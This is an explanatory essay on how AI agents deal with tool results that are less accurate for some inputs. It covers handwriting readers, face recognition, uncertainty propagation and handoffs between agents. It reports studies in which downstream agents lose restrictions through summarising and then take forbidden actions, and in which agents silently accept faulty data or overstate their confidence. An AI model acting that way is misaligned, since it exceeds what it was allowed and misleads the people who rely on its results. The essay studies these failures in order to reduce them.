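# How AI agents should handle results from tools that are less accurate for some inputs

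## Why a tool's average accuracy can mislead an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. Some tools are ordinary programs, such as a calculator or a database query. Others are AI systems, such as speech recognisers, document readers, image classifiers or other agents. A tool result is whatever a call returns, and a handoff is the point where one component's output becomes another's input.

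Tools built on machine learning are usually more accurate for some inputs than others. A speech recogniser may transcribe one accent almost perfectly and another badly, and a document reader may read print well but handwriting poorly. Researchers have measured these differences for decades, mostly with human users in mind. When an agent uses the tool, a wrong result can pass through several further steps before any person sees it. An agent that has only the tool's average accuracy cannot tell which results are more likely to be wrong.

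### From tool call to final answer

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes tool use as a sequence of steps. The agent starts from a task input *x*, chooses a tool and writes an input *i* for it. The tool returns an output *o*. The agent reads *o* together with the context *c* (instructions, documentation, earlier results) and produces its answer *ŷ*. In a longer task, *o* also shapes the input to the next tool, so a mistake in one call carries into the next. In one of the paper's examples, an object detector labels a tomato as an apple, and the action planner then plans for an apple.

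A tool's output *o* is right only if the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself predicts correctly. An agent has some control over the input and context but almost none over the tool's predictions, so it can get the input and context right and still receive a wrong result.

Some wrong results don't affect the task. Sun and colleagues count an error as critical only if the distance between the tool's output *o* and the correct output *o\** exceeds a threshold ε, beyond which performance on the whole task falls. If the task is about the tomato, mislabelling it ruins the task, while mislabelling a loaf of bread in the same picture does no harm.

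### Errors that arrive without a message

When a tool times out or returns an error message, the agent can see the failure and correct its input, try again or switch to another tool. A silent error is a wrong result that arrives in the normal format with no error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes well-formed responses that have a success status code but contain a wrong number. These responses are also internally consistent, so no check on the response alone can expose the error.

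Plausible wrong values spread further than error messages. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested agents that plan across large collections of tools and tracked what they did after each kind of failure. The agents never used an error message as an argument in a later tool call, although some kept looking for tools to follow the failed one. They did pass plausible wrong values into later calls, treating them as evidence. Agents also notice wrong values less often. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a well-formed wrong value.

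A result can mislead without containing a false value. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) therefore also counts incomplete, transformed or ambiguous results as silent failures when nothing discloses the limitation. An example is a search that returns half the relevant records but looks complete.

Document readers and speech recognisers tend to fail silently, because they produce text whether or not it matches the page or recording. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, tested 17 AI models on handwritten maternity records from South Africa. When a model could not interpret a field, it left the field blank, filled in the closest plausible value or made something up, without flagging any uncertainty.

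### Average and conditional accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of results that are right over all inputs, while conditional accuracy is the share that are right for one kind of input. A tool can have high average accuracy and still be wrong on every input of one kind. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical test set with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong scores 90%. The paper recommends disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group. Testers can do the same for conditions such as lighting, language or handwriting.

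In an invented case with less extreme numbers, an agent processes application forms with a document reader. The reader gets 99% of typed fields and 88% of handwritten fields right. Four fifths of the fields are typed, so the reader's average accuracy is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 88% = 96.8%.

| Kind of field | Fields in every 1,000 | Accuracy | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 800 | 99% | 8 |
| Handwritten | 200 | 88% | 24 |
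| All | 1,000 | 96.8% | 32 |

The tool's average accuracy of 96.8% doesn't apply to either kind of field. Its error rate is 3.2% overall, but about 1% on typed fields and 12% on handwritten ones, which make up a fifth of the fields and contain three quarters of the errors. The average also depends on the share of fields that applicants fill in by hand. At an office where half the fields are handwritten, the same tool would average 93.5%.

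The gap widens when a decision needs several fields at once. Suppose it depends on ten fields whose errors are independent. An agent working from the average would expect all ten to be right 72% of the time, but the true figure is 90% if the fields are typed and 28% if they are handwritten. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one person's handwriting tends to be hard to read throughout, and the average doesn't show this either.

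A confidence score attached to each result could help if it is calibrated within each kind of input, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the tool is right on that kind. The score should be close to 99% for typed fields and 88% for handwritten ones. A reader that reported 96.8% confidence on every field would be perfectly calibrated over the whole pile, but its score would be too low for typed fields and too high for handwritten ones. Sun and colleagues treat well-calibrated scores as the easier case for detecting a tool's errors. When a tool is confidently wrong, the agent has to rely on indirect signs, such as two tools that disagree or repeated attempts that give different answers.

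Real forms can be much harder than the invented ones. On 49 real maternity records, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall in the tests by Pather and colleagues, got 85% of fields right. Many of those fields were empty, and correctly reporting them as empty counted as a success. Without them, the figure was 78%. It was 96% in the medical history section, which consists mainly of fixed choices, and 53% in the investigations section, where staff had squeezed dates and notes into spaces too small for them. GPT-5.4 scored 89% on dates and numbers with empty fields included and 39% without. (All of these percentages are medians across forms.) Forty-nine forms of a single type are a small sample, and the exact percentages will not carry over to other paperwork, but easy items will raise the average there too.

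### Random and concentrated errors

If the reader's 32 errors per thousand fell at random, 96.8% would be the right figure for every field, and an agent with no other information could do no better than treat all fields alike. Concentrated errors are more dangerous if the agent ignores the pattern but easier to manage if it uses it, because a visible feature of the input (here, handwriting) predicts them. Retries are also less likely to fix concentrated errors, because a reader that cannot make out someone's handwriting may well fail the same way twice, whereas a random error will probably not recur.

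Comparing a tool's mean error rate with its median is a quick way to see whether its errors are concentrated in a few inputs. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) measured the character error rates of document readers on typewritten pages from the period of the Uruguayan dictatorship. One reader, Qianfan-OCR, had a median error rate of 4.45% per document and a mean of 23.75%. At least half the documents had error rates of 4.45% or lower, but a minority had so many errors that they raised the mean to about five times the median. Sometimes the cause is as simple as page orientation. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of scanned cognitive and behavioural assessments, found that performance dropped systematically on pages scanned upside down.

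### A case about people: police face recognition

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an official test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the software that UK police forces were using to search custody photographs. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns candidates whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images balanced by gender and ethnicity. In 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any candidate returned was a false match.

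At a threshold of 0.8, those searches produced a false match 2.7% of the time. The rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The sample included only 60 Black women, so their rate is imprecise (the standard error is 2.6 percentage points), but the gap between Black women and Black men is statistically significant.

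Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed false matches for every group, but it also caused more missed matches. The share of searches that found a person who was in the database fell from 99.0% to 91.9%. As with false matches at the lower threshold, the results differed by group, at 97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards institute that tests such software, attributes the two errors to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on image quality, which suffers, for instance, when photographs of people with dark skin are under-exposed. False matches vary between groups even when the images are good, which can happen when the training data has few examples of a group. A description of the inputs a tool handles badly therefore has to specify the kind of error and the setting.

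These figures cover only the software. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test, a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and police treat results as intelligence, not evidence. The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm. An agent that used the candidate list directly in its next step would have none of the human checks.

### A case about documents: the same pages, photographed badly

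In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed 1,355 digital pages and captured each one under five conditions: scanning, warping, photographing from a screen, uneven lighting and skew. The content stayed the same, so differences in score between conditions come from the capture. The score, out of 100, combines results for text, tables and formulas, and is not the percentage of fields that are correct.

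On one document-reading benchmark, DeepSeek-OCR 2 scored 73.01 overall, but 89.59 on scanned pages and 61.28 on skewed ones, which are photographed at an angle. Gemini-3 Pro scored 89.47 on scanned pages and 89.45 on skewed ones. Someone who tested both tools only on clean scans would have thought them equally accurate, but they are 28 points apart on skewed pages. The best reader in the comparison, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, scored between 92.48 and 94.74 in all five conditions. Baidu's PaddlePaddle group made both that reader and the benchmark, so the reader's first place deserves some caution. But the November 2026 survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* lists a reader from another company, Xiaomi-OCR-0, that scored at least 91.69 in every condition on the same test.

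Uneven reliability is therefore not inevitable, and it seems reasonable to hope that better tools will eliminate it in page capture, but the record elsewhere is worse. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap in word error rate (roughly, the share of words a transcript gets wrong) ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the datasets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two. Picking the worst accent each time makes the gaps look large, but it does not explain why they persist. In one dataset the error rate for the selected accent rose by 65 percentage points from one system to the next, so an upgrade can create a weakness that the old tool did not have.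 Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) that disparities also remained in the US face recognition results of September 2026.

### Known and unknown weaknesses

An agent can allow for a tool's weakness only if someone has found it. A tool's weak range is the set of inputs for which people know its conditional accuracy is low. For example, *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a document reader and states that its transcription of handwriting "remains inconsistent" and that it transcribes some non-Latin scripts less faithfully. Handwriting is in that reader's weak range, even though the statement gives no error rate.

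Other weaknesses stay unknown because nobody has tested for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on benchmark datasets in the technical reports for the speech recognisers in their study. Only 12 took any account of accent. A developer can report excellent averages on the other 49 without knowing how the system handles Vietnamese English.

Some people may also know about a tool's weakness while others who need to know do not. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that the office, which regulates data protection in the UK, had learned of the bias in the police software only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. An agent is in a similar position if the tool's weak range appears in a model card (a short document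 on what a model is for and where it performs worse) that is never added to the agent's context.

### What an agent can do with a doubtful result

If the agent knows that a field is handwritten and that its text-reading tool is less accurate on handwriting, it can pass the value on along with its uncertainty, so that later steps and the final reader can allow for it. It can confirm the value first by asking the applicant or consulting a second source. It can decline to act on the value and say so. Or it can choose among these options by weighing the harm of a wrong value against the inconvenience of a delay or a question. That choice can be made by the agent or by a gate, which is a rule outside the agent that decides whether a result may be used.

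If nobody decides whether to accept the value, the agent accepts it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) calls this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent takes in faulty data on first contact, before any retry, without detecting a problem. At the form-processing office, that would put 24 wrong handwritten values into every thousand fields, and the agent would rely on them as much as on the typed ones.

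## The case for passing the result on with its uncertainty

Suppose the document reader at the form-processing office returns a monthly rent of £710 from a handwritten field. The agent could pass the figure to the next step with a note that the field is handwritten and that the reader misreads about one in eight such fields. This is called uncertainty propagation, carrying the uncertainty of an early step into later steps and the final answer.

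### Why the recipient should have the caveat

The agent often doesn't know what the figure is for, but the person or program that uses it does. The same rent might decide whether a family receives a benefit, or it might only be one entry in a statistical return. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a handoff transfers responsibility as well as information. The recipient may act on the result, check it, revise it or build on it, and can't choose sensibly without knowing how uncertain the result is.

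A caveat also takes only a sentence to add, whereas asking the applicant may take days and declining to act leaves the form unprocessed. It keeps correct data in use, too. In the example, an agent that withheld every handwritten value would lose 176 correct values for every 24 errors it avoided.

Leaving the caveat out misleads the recipient, because a number in a properly formatted field looks as if someone has validated it. Shi and colleagues tested several language models and found that every one was less overconfident about an earlier component's output when that output came with an uncertainty signal.

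### How errors add up over several fields

Doubt grows when a result depends on several values, as in the ten-field decision earlier. Suppose the office needs a total of five fields, and the total is right only if all five are. If errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- five typed fields: 0.99⁵ = 0.951
- four typed fields and one handwritten: 0.99⁴ × 0.88 = 0.845
- five handwritten fields: 0.88⁵ = 0.528

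If errors were independent, the total on the fully handwritten form would be right 52.8% of the time, but errors in one person's handwriting probably aren't independent. If the reader always got either all five entries right or all five wrong, the total would be right 88% of the time. If no form ever had more than one error, the total would be right only 40% of the time (1 − 5 × 0.12). The true figure is between these limits, and 52.8% is a reasonable working value only if nobody has measured how the errors cluster.

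### Combining the agent's uncertainty with the tool's

Multiplication works when every value is simply right or wrong and the agent adds no errors of its own. A more general method uses entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", a typed field has an entropy of 0.08 bits and a handwritten field has 0.53 bits. Using the average accuracy for both would give each an entropy of 0.20 bits.

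Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, use entropy to combine the agent's uncertainty with the tool's. Let *x* be the prompt, *a* the agent's call to the tool, *z* the tool's result and *y* the agent's final answer. The agent writes the call from the prompt, the tool produces a result from the call, and the agent answers from the prompt and the result. The joint probability is therefore

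p(y, z, a | x) = p(y | z, x) · p(z | a) · p(a | x)

The middle factor describes the tool and the other two describe the agent. The entropies of the three factors add up to the total uncertainty about the call, the result and the answer together. To get the uncertainty about the answer alone, subtract whatever someone who had seen the answer would still not know about the call and the result:

H(y | x) = [H(a | x) − H(a | x, y)] + [H(z | a) − H(z | x, y, a)] + H(y | z, x)

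The two subtracted terms are very hard to compute, because they involve summing over all the texts a model could write. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy avoid them by assuming two conditions. One is that the answer depends so closely on the tool's result that anyone who sees the answer can infer the result, which makes H(z | x, y, a) close to zero. The other is that the prompt contains everything the agent needs to write the call, so the answer reveals little more about it, and H(a | x) and H(a | x, y) roughly cancel. What remains is a simple sum:

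H(y | x) ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

The uncertainty of the answer is roughly the agent's uncertainty given the tool's result, plus the tool's own uncertainty. If the agent just copies the rent from the reader, the first term is zero, so an agent that examined only its own uncertainty would report none. The answer still has all of the reader's uncertainty, which is 0.08 bits for a typed field and 0.53 bits for a handwritten one.

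The sum can overstate the uncertainty when the answer uses only part of the result. If the agent reports only whether the rent is below £1,000, £710 and £110 lead to the same answer, so the reader's doubt about the first digit doesn't matter. The term H(z | x, y, a) is then large, and the agent should not drop it.

Tests of the method used questions that an agent could answer only by calling a classifier. By design, the classifier picked a class at random for half the items and gave the correct class a high probability for the other half. A statistic called AUROC measured how well each uncertainty score separated wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3 8B on questions about iris flowers, the agent's uncertainty alone scored 0.615,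 the tool's alone 0.806 and the sum of the two 0.845. On questions about diabetes, the figures were 0.663, 0.642 and 0.791.

The sum was usually the best score, but not always by much. For the Mistral 7B model on the diabetes questions, the tool's uncertainty alone did about as well (0.781 against 0.782). The gains were also smaller when the tool was a document search, where the model could answer some questions from memory. More seriously, the method assumes the tool's uncertainty is known. The experimenters knew the classifier's probabilities because they had built it, but an agent using somebody else's document reader needs a published conditional accuracy or a calibrated score.

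### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

In a task with many steps, some of the uncertainty at one step can come from earlier steps. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) separates this inherited uncertainty from the rest using mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A.

Let *yₜ* be the agent's decision at step *t*. Its uncertainty before anyone knows the earlier decisions is H(yₜ | x). Learning the decision just before it removes some of that uncertainty:

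H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; yₜ₋₁ | x)

The same step applies to the first term on the right, this time with the decision at step *t* − 2, and so on back to the start of the task. The result is

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where *i* runs from 1 to *t* − 1. The first term is the intrinsic uncertainty, which would remain even if every earlier decision were settled. The sum is the inherited uncertainty.

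Suppose one step settles on a reading of the rent and the next adds it to the applicant's other costs. The addition has no intrinsic uncertainty given that reading, so all the uncertainty in the total is inherited. If asked how sure it is of its addition, the agent would answer confidently, even though the rent could have been misread.

UProp estimates the inherited part by sampling, because computing it exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might have taken. At each step it draws ten possible decisions and follows one of them, until the task ends, and it repeats the whole run ten times. If the ten alternatives at an earlier step were nearly the same, that step passes on little uncertainty. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp's average AUROC across five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best method that just averaged the uncertainty of each step. Dropping the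 inherited part lowered the scores by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points. Intrinsic uncertainty contributed most in the first few steps, and inherited uncertainty dominated after that.

This method calls for caution with unreliable tools for two reasons. UProp adds up the totals from all the steps, so it counts an early doubt again at every later step that inherits it. Its score is therefore better for ranking runs by risk than as a literal entropy. More importantly, the derivation assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine what the environment returns. UProp samples only the agent's alternatives, so if a handwriting-recognition tool misreads the same text the same way every time, all the samples agree and the estimate stays low. An agent would have to add the tool's own uncertainty, as Lymperopoulos and Sarathy do.

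### How uncertainty disappears at a handoff

The main objection to passing uncertainty on is that it often doesn't reach the next tool. Shi and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. The agent gives the queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. The entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, which is almost the maximum for three options. The agent sends the top query in both cases, so the search engine receives the same text.

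When a result is passed on without its uncertainty, the recipient cannot tell from the text alone whether that uncertainty was high or low, because the text is the same either way. The recipient can still look for other evidence, such as a contradiction with another document, but this gives a new estimate and does not recover the original uncertainty. Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for this effect, in which an uncertain decision becomes a well-formed query, data field or fluent answer, and later components rely on it more than they should.

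Adding a caveat does not fully solve the problem if a later agent rewrites it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using firm restrictions on what the next agent may do, which are stronger than caveats. In a typical task, a reviewing agent noted that nobody had approved sharing a document and that the next agent must not send it. A second agent wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. The reviewer identified the restriction correctly in all 1,296 trials.

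When the handoff contained the original restriction, the restriction always stayed intact and the last agent never took a forbidden action. When the handoff went through several rounds of summarising, the restriction weakened or vanished in 97.2% of trials, and the last agent took a forbidden action in 31.9%. Often the handoff still mentioned the topic but no longer presented the restriction as binding. In one example, it mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. When the summary kept a fixed set of fields, the restriction weakened in only 27.8% of trials, and no forbidden action followed.

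The experimenters also took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and restored the missing parts: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The share of trials in which the last agent recognised the restriction rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, restoring only the instruction to stop also reduced forbidden actions to zero, while restoring only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%.

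These rates do not predict how often caveats fail in ordinary use. The experimenters chose summarising procedures that put pressure on the restriction, and they told the last agent not to stop because of a caveat alone. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, the restriction weakened in 70.4% of trials with DS-V4-Pro and 2.9% with GPT-5.4, both with extended reasoning turned off. But a statement that a value may be wrong is weaker than an order to stop, so there is little reason to expect it to survive summarising better than the order did. An agent system can reduce the risk by storing the caveat in a field next to the value, where later agents copy it without rephrasing.

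### A score, a sentence or a list of alternatives

The form of the caveat determines what the recipient can do with it. For the handwritten rent, the agent might pass on any of the following. (The probabilities in the list are invented.)

| Form | Example | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | £710, 88% | A number that the recipient can combine with others or compare with a threshold | The reason for the doubt and the other possible values |
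| Sentence | £710, handwritten; the 7 may be a 1 | The reason for the doubt and what to check | The size of the risk, unless the sentence gives it |
| List | £710 (88%), £110 (9%), other (3%) | The alternatives and how likely each one is | The reason for the doubt |

The five-field calculation needs numerical scores because verbal descriptions of uncertainty can't be multiplied. The recipient can use a list of possible readings to tell whether the doubt affects the decision. If rent must be below £1,000, both readings lead to the same outcome, and only the remaining 3% could change it. If the limit is £500, the two readings lead to different outcomes, so the recipient should check the page.

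Shi and colleagues compared several forms of handoff from a small model, Qwen-1.5B, that answered questions using web search. They sampled 20 answers to each question and labelled the model uncertain if the answers varied a lot in meaning. They then tested whether a second component could recover this label from the handoff. The AUROC was 0.618 with the answer alone, 0.667 with an added score, and 0.785 with an added written description of the uncertainty. It was 0.874 when the handoff included part of the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces its text.

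The low result for scores is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The labels were based on the entropy of the 20 answers, so a score equal to that entropy would have recovered the labels almost perfectly. The experiment shows only that the particular score in the handoff was poor. It also measured whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were wrong.

A later paper from the same group tests whether richer handoffs lead to better final answers. In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, the first agent passes on a list of possible answers, each with a weight and a compressed piece of its hidden state. When new evidence arrives, the recipient mixes the inherited weights with the probabilities that the evidence suggests:

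w̃ᵢ = (1 − α) bᵢ + α pᵢ

Here *bᵢ* is the inherited weight of answer *i*, *pᵢ* is its probability according to the new evidence, and *α* sets how much the new evidence counts. A trained component then raises or lowers each weight according to how well the evidence fits that answer, and the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

In one recorded case, a statistics question with four options, the first agent gave the wrong answer D a weight of 0.92 and the right answer B a weight of 0.05. After a second agent worked through the problem, B rose to 0.77, and after a check it reached 0.87. From a score alone, the recipient would have learned that D was probably right, but nothing about B. The researchers picked this case after the fact because it worked.

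The broader results are more modest. On 1,000 yes/no questions, the first agent got 709 right. After the new evidence arrived, a recipient with only the list of probabilities got 781 right, one with a short text summary of the first agent's evidence got 825, and one with the full LProp handoff got 840. On 512 harder questions that required combining several documents, the first agent got 245 right and the three recipients got 242, 254 and 263, so the probabilities alone didn't help. The text summary achieved most of LProp's improvement on the yes/no questions and about half of it on the harder ones.

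LProp's practical advantage is that it processes less text, using 578 tokens (word fragments) per question on the yes/no questions, against 4,733 for a method that stores written explanations and reconsiders them at each step. But it needs access to the model's hidden states and separate training for each model, and the tests used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An agent that reads forms through a commercial service normally has no access to hidden states, so its realistic choice is a text note containing a number and the plausible alternatives.

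### Which tools make agents overconfident

A caveat can mislead the recipient if its number is wrong, and agents are often bad at judging their own reliability. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that how well they do this depends on the type of tool. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to state its confidence without tools, when prompted to use a tool, and after training in tool use. To make the comparison fair, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

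Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in those answers rose from 86% without search to 91% with a prompt and 97% after training. Running code made the model less confident in its wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the average fell from 97% without code to 91% with a prompt and 89% after training.

The study's explanation is that code often fails visibly, with an error message, while a search returns something whether or not it answers the question. The model then treats having searched as evidence that it is right. By this reasoning, document readers and speech recognisers should have the same effect as search, since they also return plausible text whether or not it is correct, but the study did not test them. Even in the better result, the model was 89% confident in its wrong answers, which gives the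 recipient almost no warning.

Training can help. Xuan and colleagues rewarded the model for both correct answers and honest confidence. If *q* is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one loses β₂q², where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. An agent with a probability *p* of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

which equals *p* when the two weights are the same. Honesty is then the best policy. A right answer also always earns more than a wrong one, so the model cannot do well by giving bad answers with low confidence. That gap matters. With a simpler reward that lacked it, the model's accuracy on one dataset fell to 22.3%, from 43.1% under ordinary training.

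With the new reward, accuracy on that dataset was 45.5%, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy shrank from 53 to 30 percentage points. On a dataset the model had not trained on, the gap fell from 61 to 19 points. These are large improvements, but a 19-point gap is still too big for the five-field calculation, and the study covered only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

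If someone has measured the tool's accuracy separately for each type of input, in what is called a disaggregated evaluation, the agent can report that accuracy instead of relying on its own sense of confidence. For example, it can tell the user that the tool reads 88% of handwritten fields correctly. The case for passing uncertainty on is much stronger when the number comes from such an evaluation than when the agent makes it up. The agent still has to include the caveat, though, and agents often give users no warning at all.

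### Do people act on the uncertainty?

The final result usually goes to a person, who may or may not adjust to an unreliable source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI assistant, and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

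When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants relied on AI advisors 83% of the time and on human advisors 65%.

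This supports giving people explicit caveats, because it suggests they won't discover where a tool is less accurate just by using it. A clerk who never learns which rents were wrong is in the same position as the participants without feedback. But the experiments varied the assistant's track record without giving anyone a written warning about it, so they don't show whether a caveat would have changed people's decisions. The researchers also found that conversations with the AI were much more persuasive than a plain statement of the answer, so chat may make the problem worse by weakening the effect of a warning inside a fluent explanation.

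### Specific caveats and general disclaimers

Many AI products carry a general disclaimer that the system can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Because this applies to every result, it doesn't help the recipient decide which ones to check. In a specific caveat, the agent states which value may be wrong, how likely that is and what the recipient should do: "The monthly rent is handwritten, and this reader gets about 12% of handwritten fields wrong. I recommend comparing the first digit with the scanned page before using the total."

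In the form example, 24 of the 32 errors in every 1,000 fields are in the 200 handwritten ones. A clerk who has time to check 200 fields can find all 24 if they know which fields are handwritten, but will find only about six errors if they have seen just a general disclaimer and pick fields at random.

The instruction at the end of the caveat may matter as much as the number. In the experiments by Sun, Wang and colleagues, the next agent usually ignored a missing condition unless the handoff also included an instruction to stop. People might respond differently, but "compare the first digit before using the total" is harder to overlook than "this value may be inaccurate".

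Even a specific caveat is usually a false alarm. A clerk who checks every handwritten value will find nothing wrong seven times out of eight and may well stop checking. The agent can leave out warnings that could not affect the outcome, for instance when every plausible reading of the rent is below the limit. But it can only do this if it knows what the figure is for, and the argument for passing the uncertainty on started from the fact that the agent often doesn't know this.

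## The case for confirming a result before relying on it

An agent that adds a caveat warns the recipient that the rent of £710 may be wrong, but doesn't correct the figure. If the applicant wrote £110 and nobody acts on the warning, the office works out the benefit from the wrong rent. An agent that confirms the rent first can correct it. The agent doesn't need to know what the figure is for, because a correct rent suits both a benefit decision and a statistical return.

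Checking is also easiest just after the tool returns a result, because the agent still has access to the page, the reader and perhaps the applicant. Once later steps have added the rent to other costs, the recipient may see only a total and have nothing to compare it with.

### Four ways to confirm a value

The agent can call the same reader again, send the page to a different reader, check the value against something it already knows, or ask a person.

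Calling the same reading tool again does little to fix errors that are concentrated in handwriting. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) sampled three readings from the same model and took a vote. The voted readings scored an average of 828 out of 1,000 on a document-reading benchmark, slightly below the 852 for a single reading. Weighting the repeated readings by how closely they agreed raised scores by only 2.1% on average.

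Repeating a call can do harm if the tool sends or changes something. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated office tasks in which a call sometimes took effect and then timed out. When faults were most frequent, an agent that retried blindly while recording invoices duplicated an action in 76% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent that first checked whether the action had gone through. In a separate comparison on another task, agents that only retried succeeded in about 58% of runs, those that checked and then retried if necessary in 72%, and those that checked and never retried in 80%. The study was small, with one model and 25 runs per setting in the main comparison, so the difference between 72% and 80% may be chance, but the benefit of checking before retrying is clearer.

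A different reader can catch mistakes that the first one makes every time, unless it makes them too. It seems to work better when it reads the page afresh than when it grades the first reader's transcription. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 PDF pages whose transcriptions people had scored for accuracy. They asked a second model either to grade each transcription against the page or to transcribe the page itself, so that a program could compare the two texts. Neither method is accurate enough to trust alone, but comparing texts identified the quality of a transcription better, with F1 scores (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 48 to 51, against 36 to 40 for grading. For two of the three models, grading was better at recognising near-perfect pages, but comparison was better on all the worse ones.

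An agent can check a value against known constraints without using a second model. If the form also asks for the annual rent and the reader returns £8,520, that supports a monthly rent of £710, because 12 × £710 = £8,520. If both figures were misread, they would rarely match. But this check can find only errors that break a constraint, and without the annual figure, £710 and £110 are both plausible rents.

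Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much a check for contradictions can miss. They gave pairs of language models opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check needs no answer key. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model gave consistent but wrong answers.

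Some document readers can also make a constraint useless as a check by changing the text to fit it. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten text and formulas, includes cases where models corrected students' mistakes instead of transcribing them. A reader that did this to a form could return two matching rents when the applicant had written different figures.

A person can supply information that no document-reading tool has. For example, a rental applicant knows how much the rent is, and a clerk can look at the page itself. But people are slow, and they may stop checking carefully.

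### How much agreement between two readers proves

Suppose two readers each get 88% of handwritten rents right and their errors are independent. Both are right 0.88² = 77.4% of the time and both are wrong 0.12² = 1.4% of the time. If both are wrong, they may return different values, and the agent sees that something is amiss. Even if their wrong values always matched, the share of agreed values that are wrong would be

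0.0144 / (0.7744 + 0.0144) = 1.8%

Agreement therefore cuts the chance of an error from 12% to at most about 1.8%.

Now suppose the readers share four fifths of their errors and return the same wrong value each time. Both are wrong 0.8 × 0.12 = 9.6% of the time and both are right 85.6% of the time, so the error rate among agreed values is

0.096 / (0.856 + 0.096) = 10.1%

The agent has paid for a second reading and has hardly reduced the risk.

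Errors that two sources tend to make on the same inputs are called correlated errors. For two sources with error rates *p₁* and *p₂* and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues use the standard formula

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

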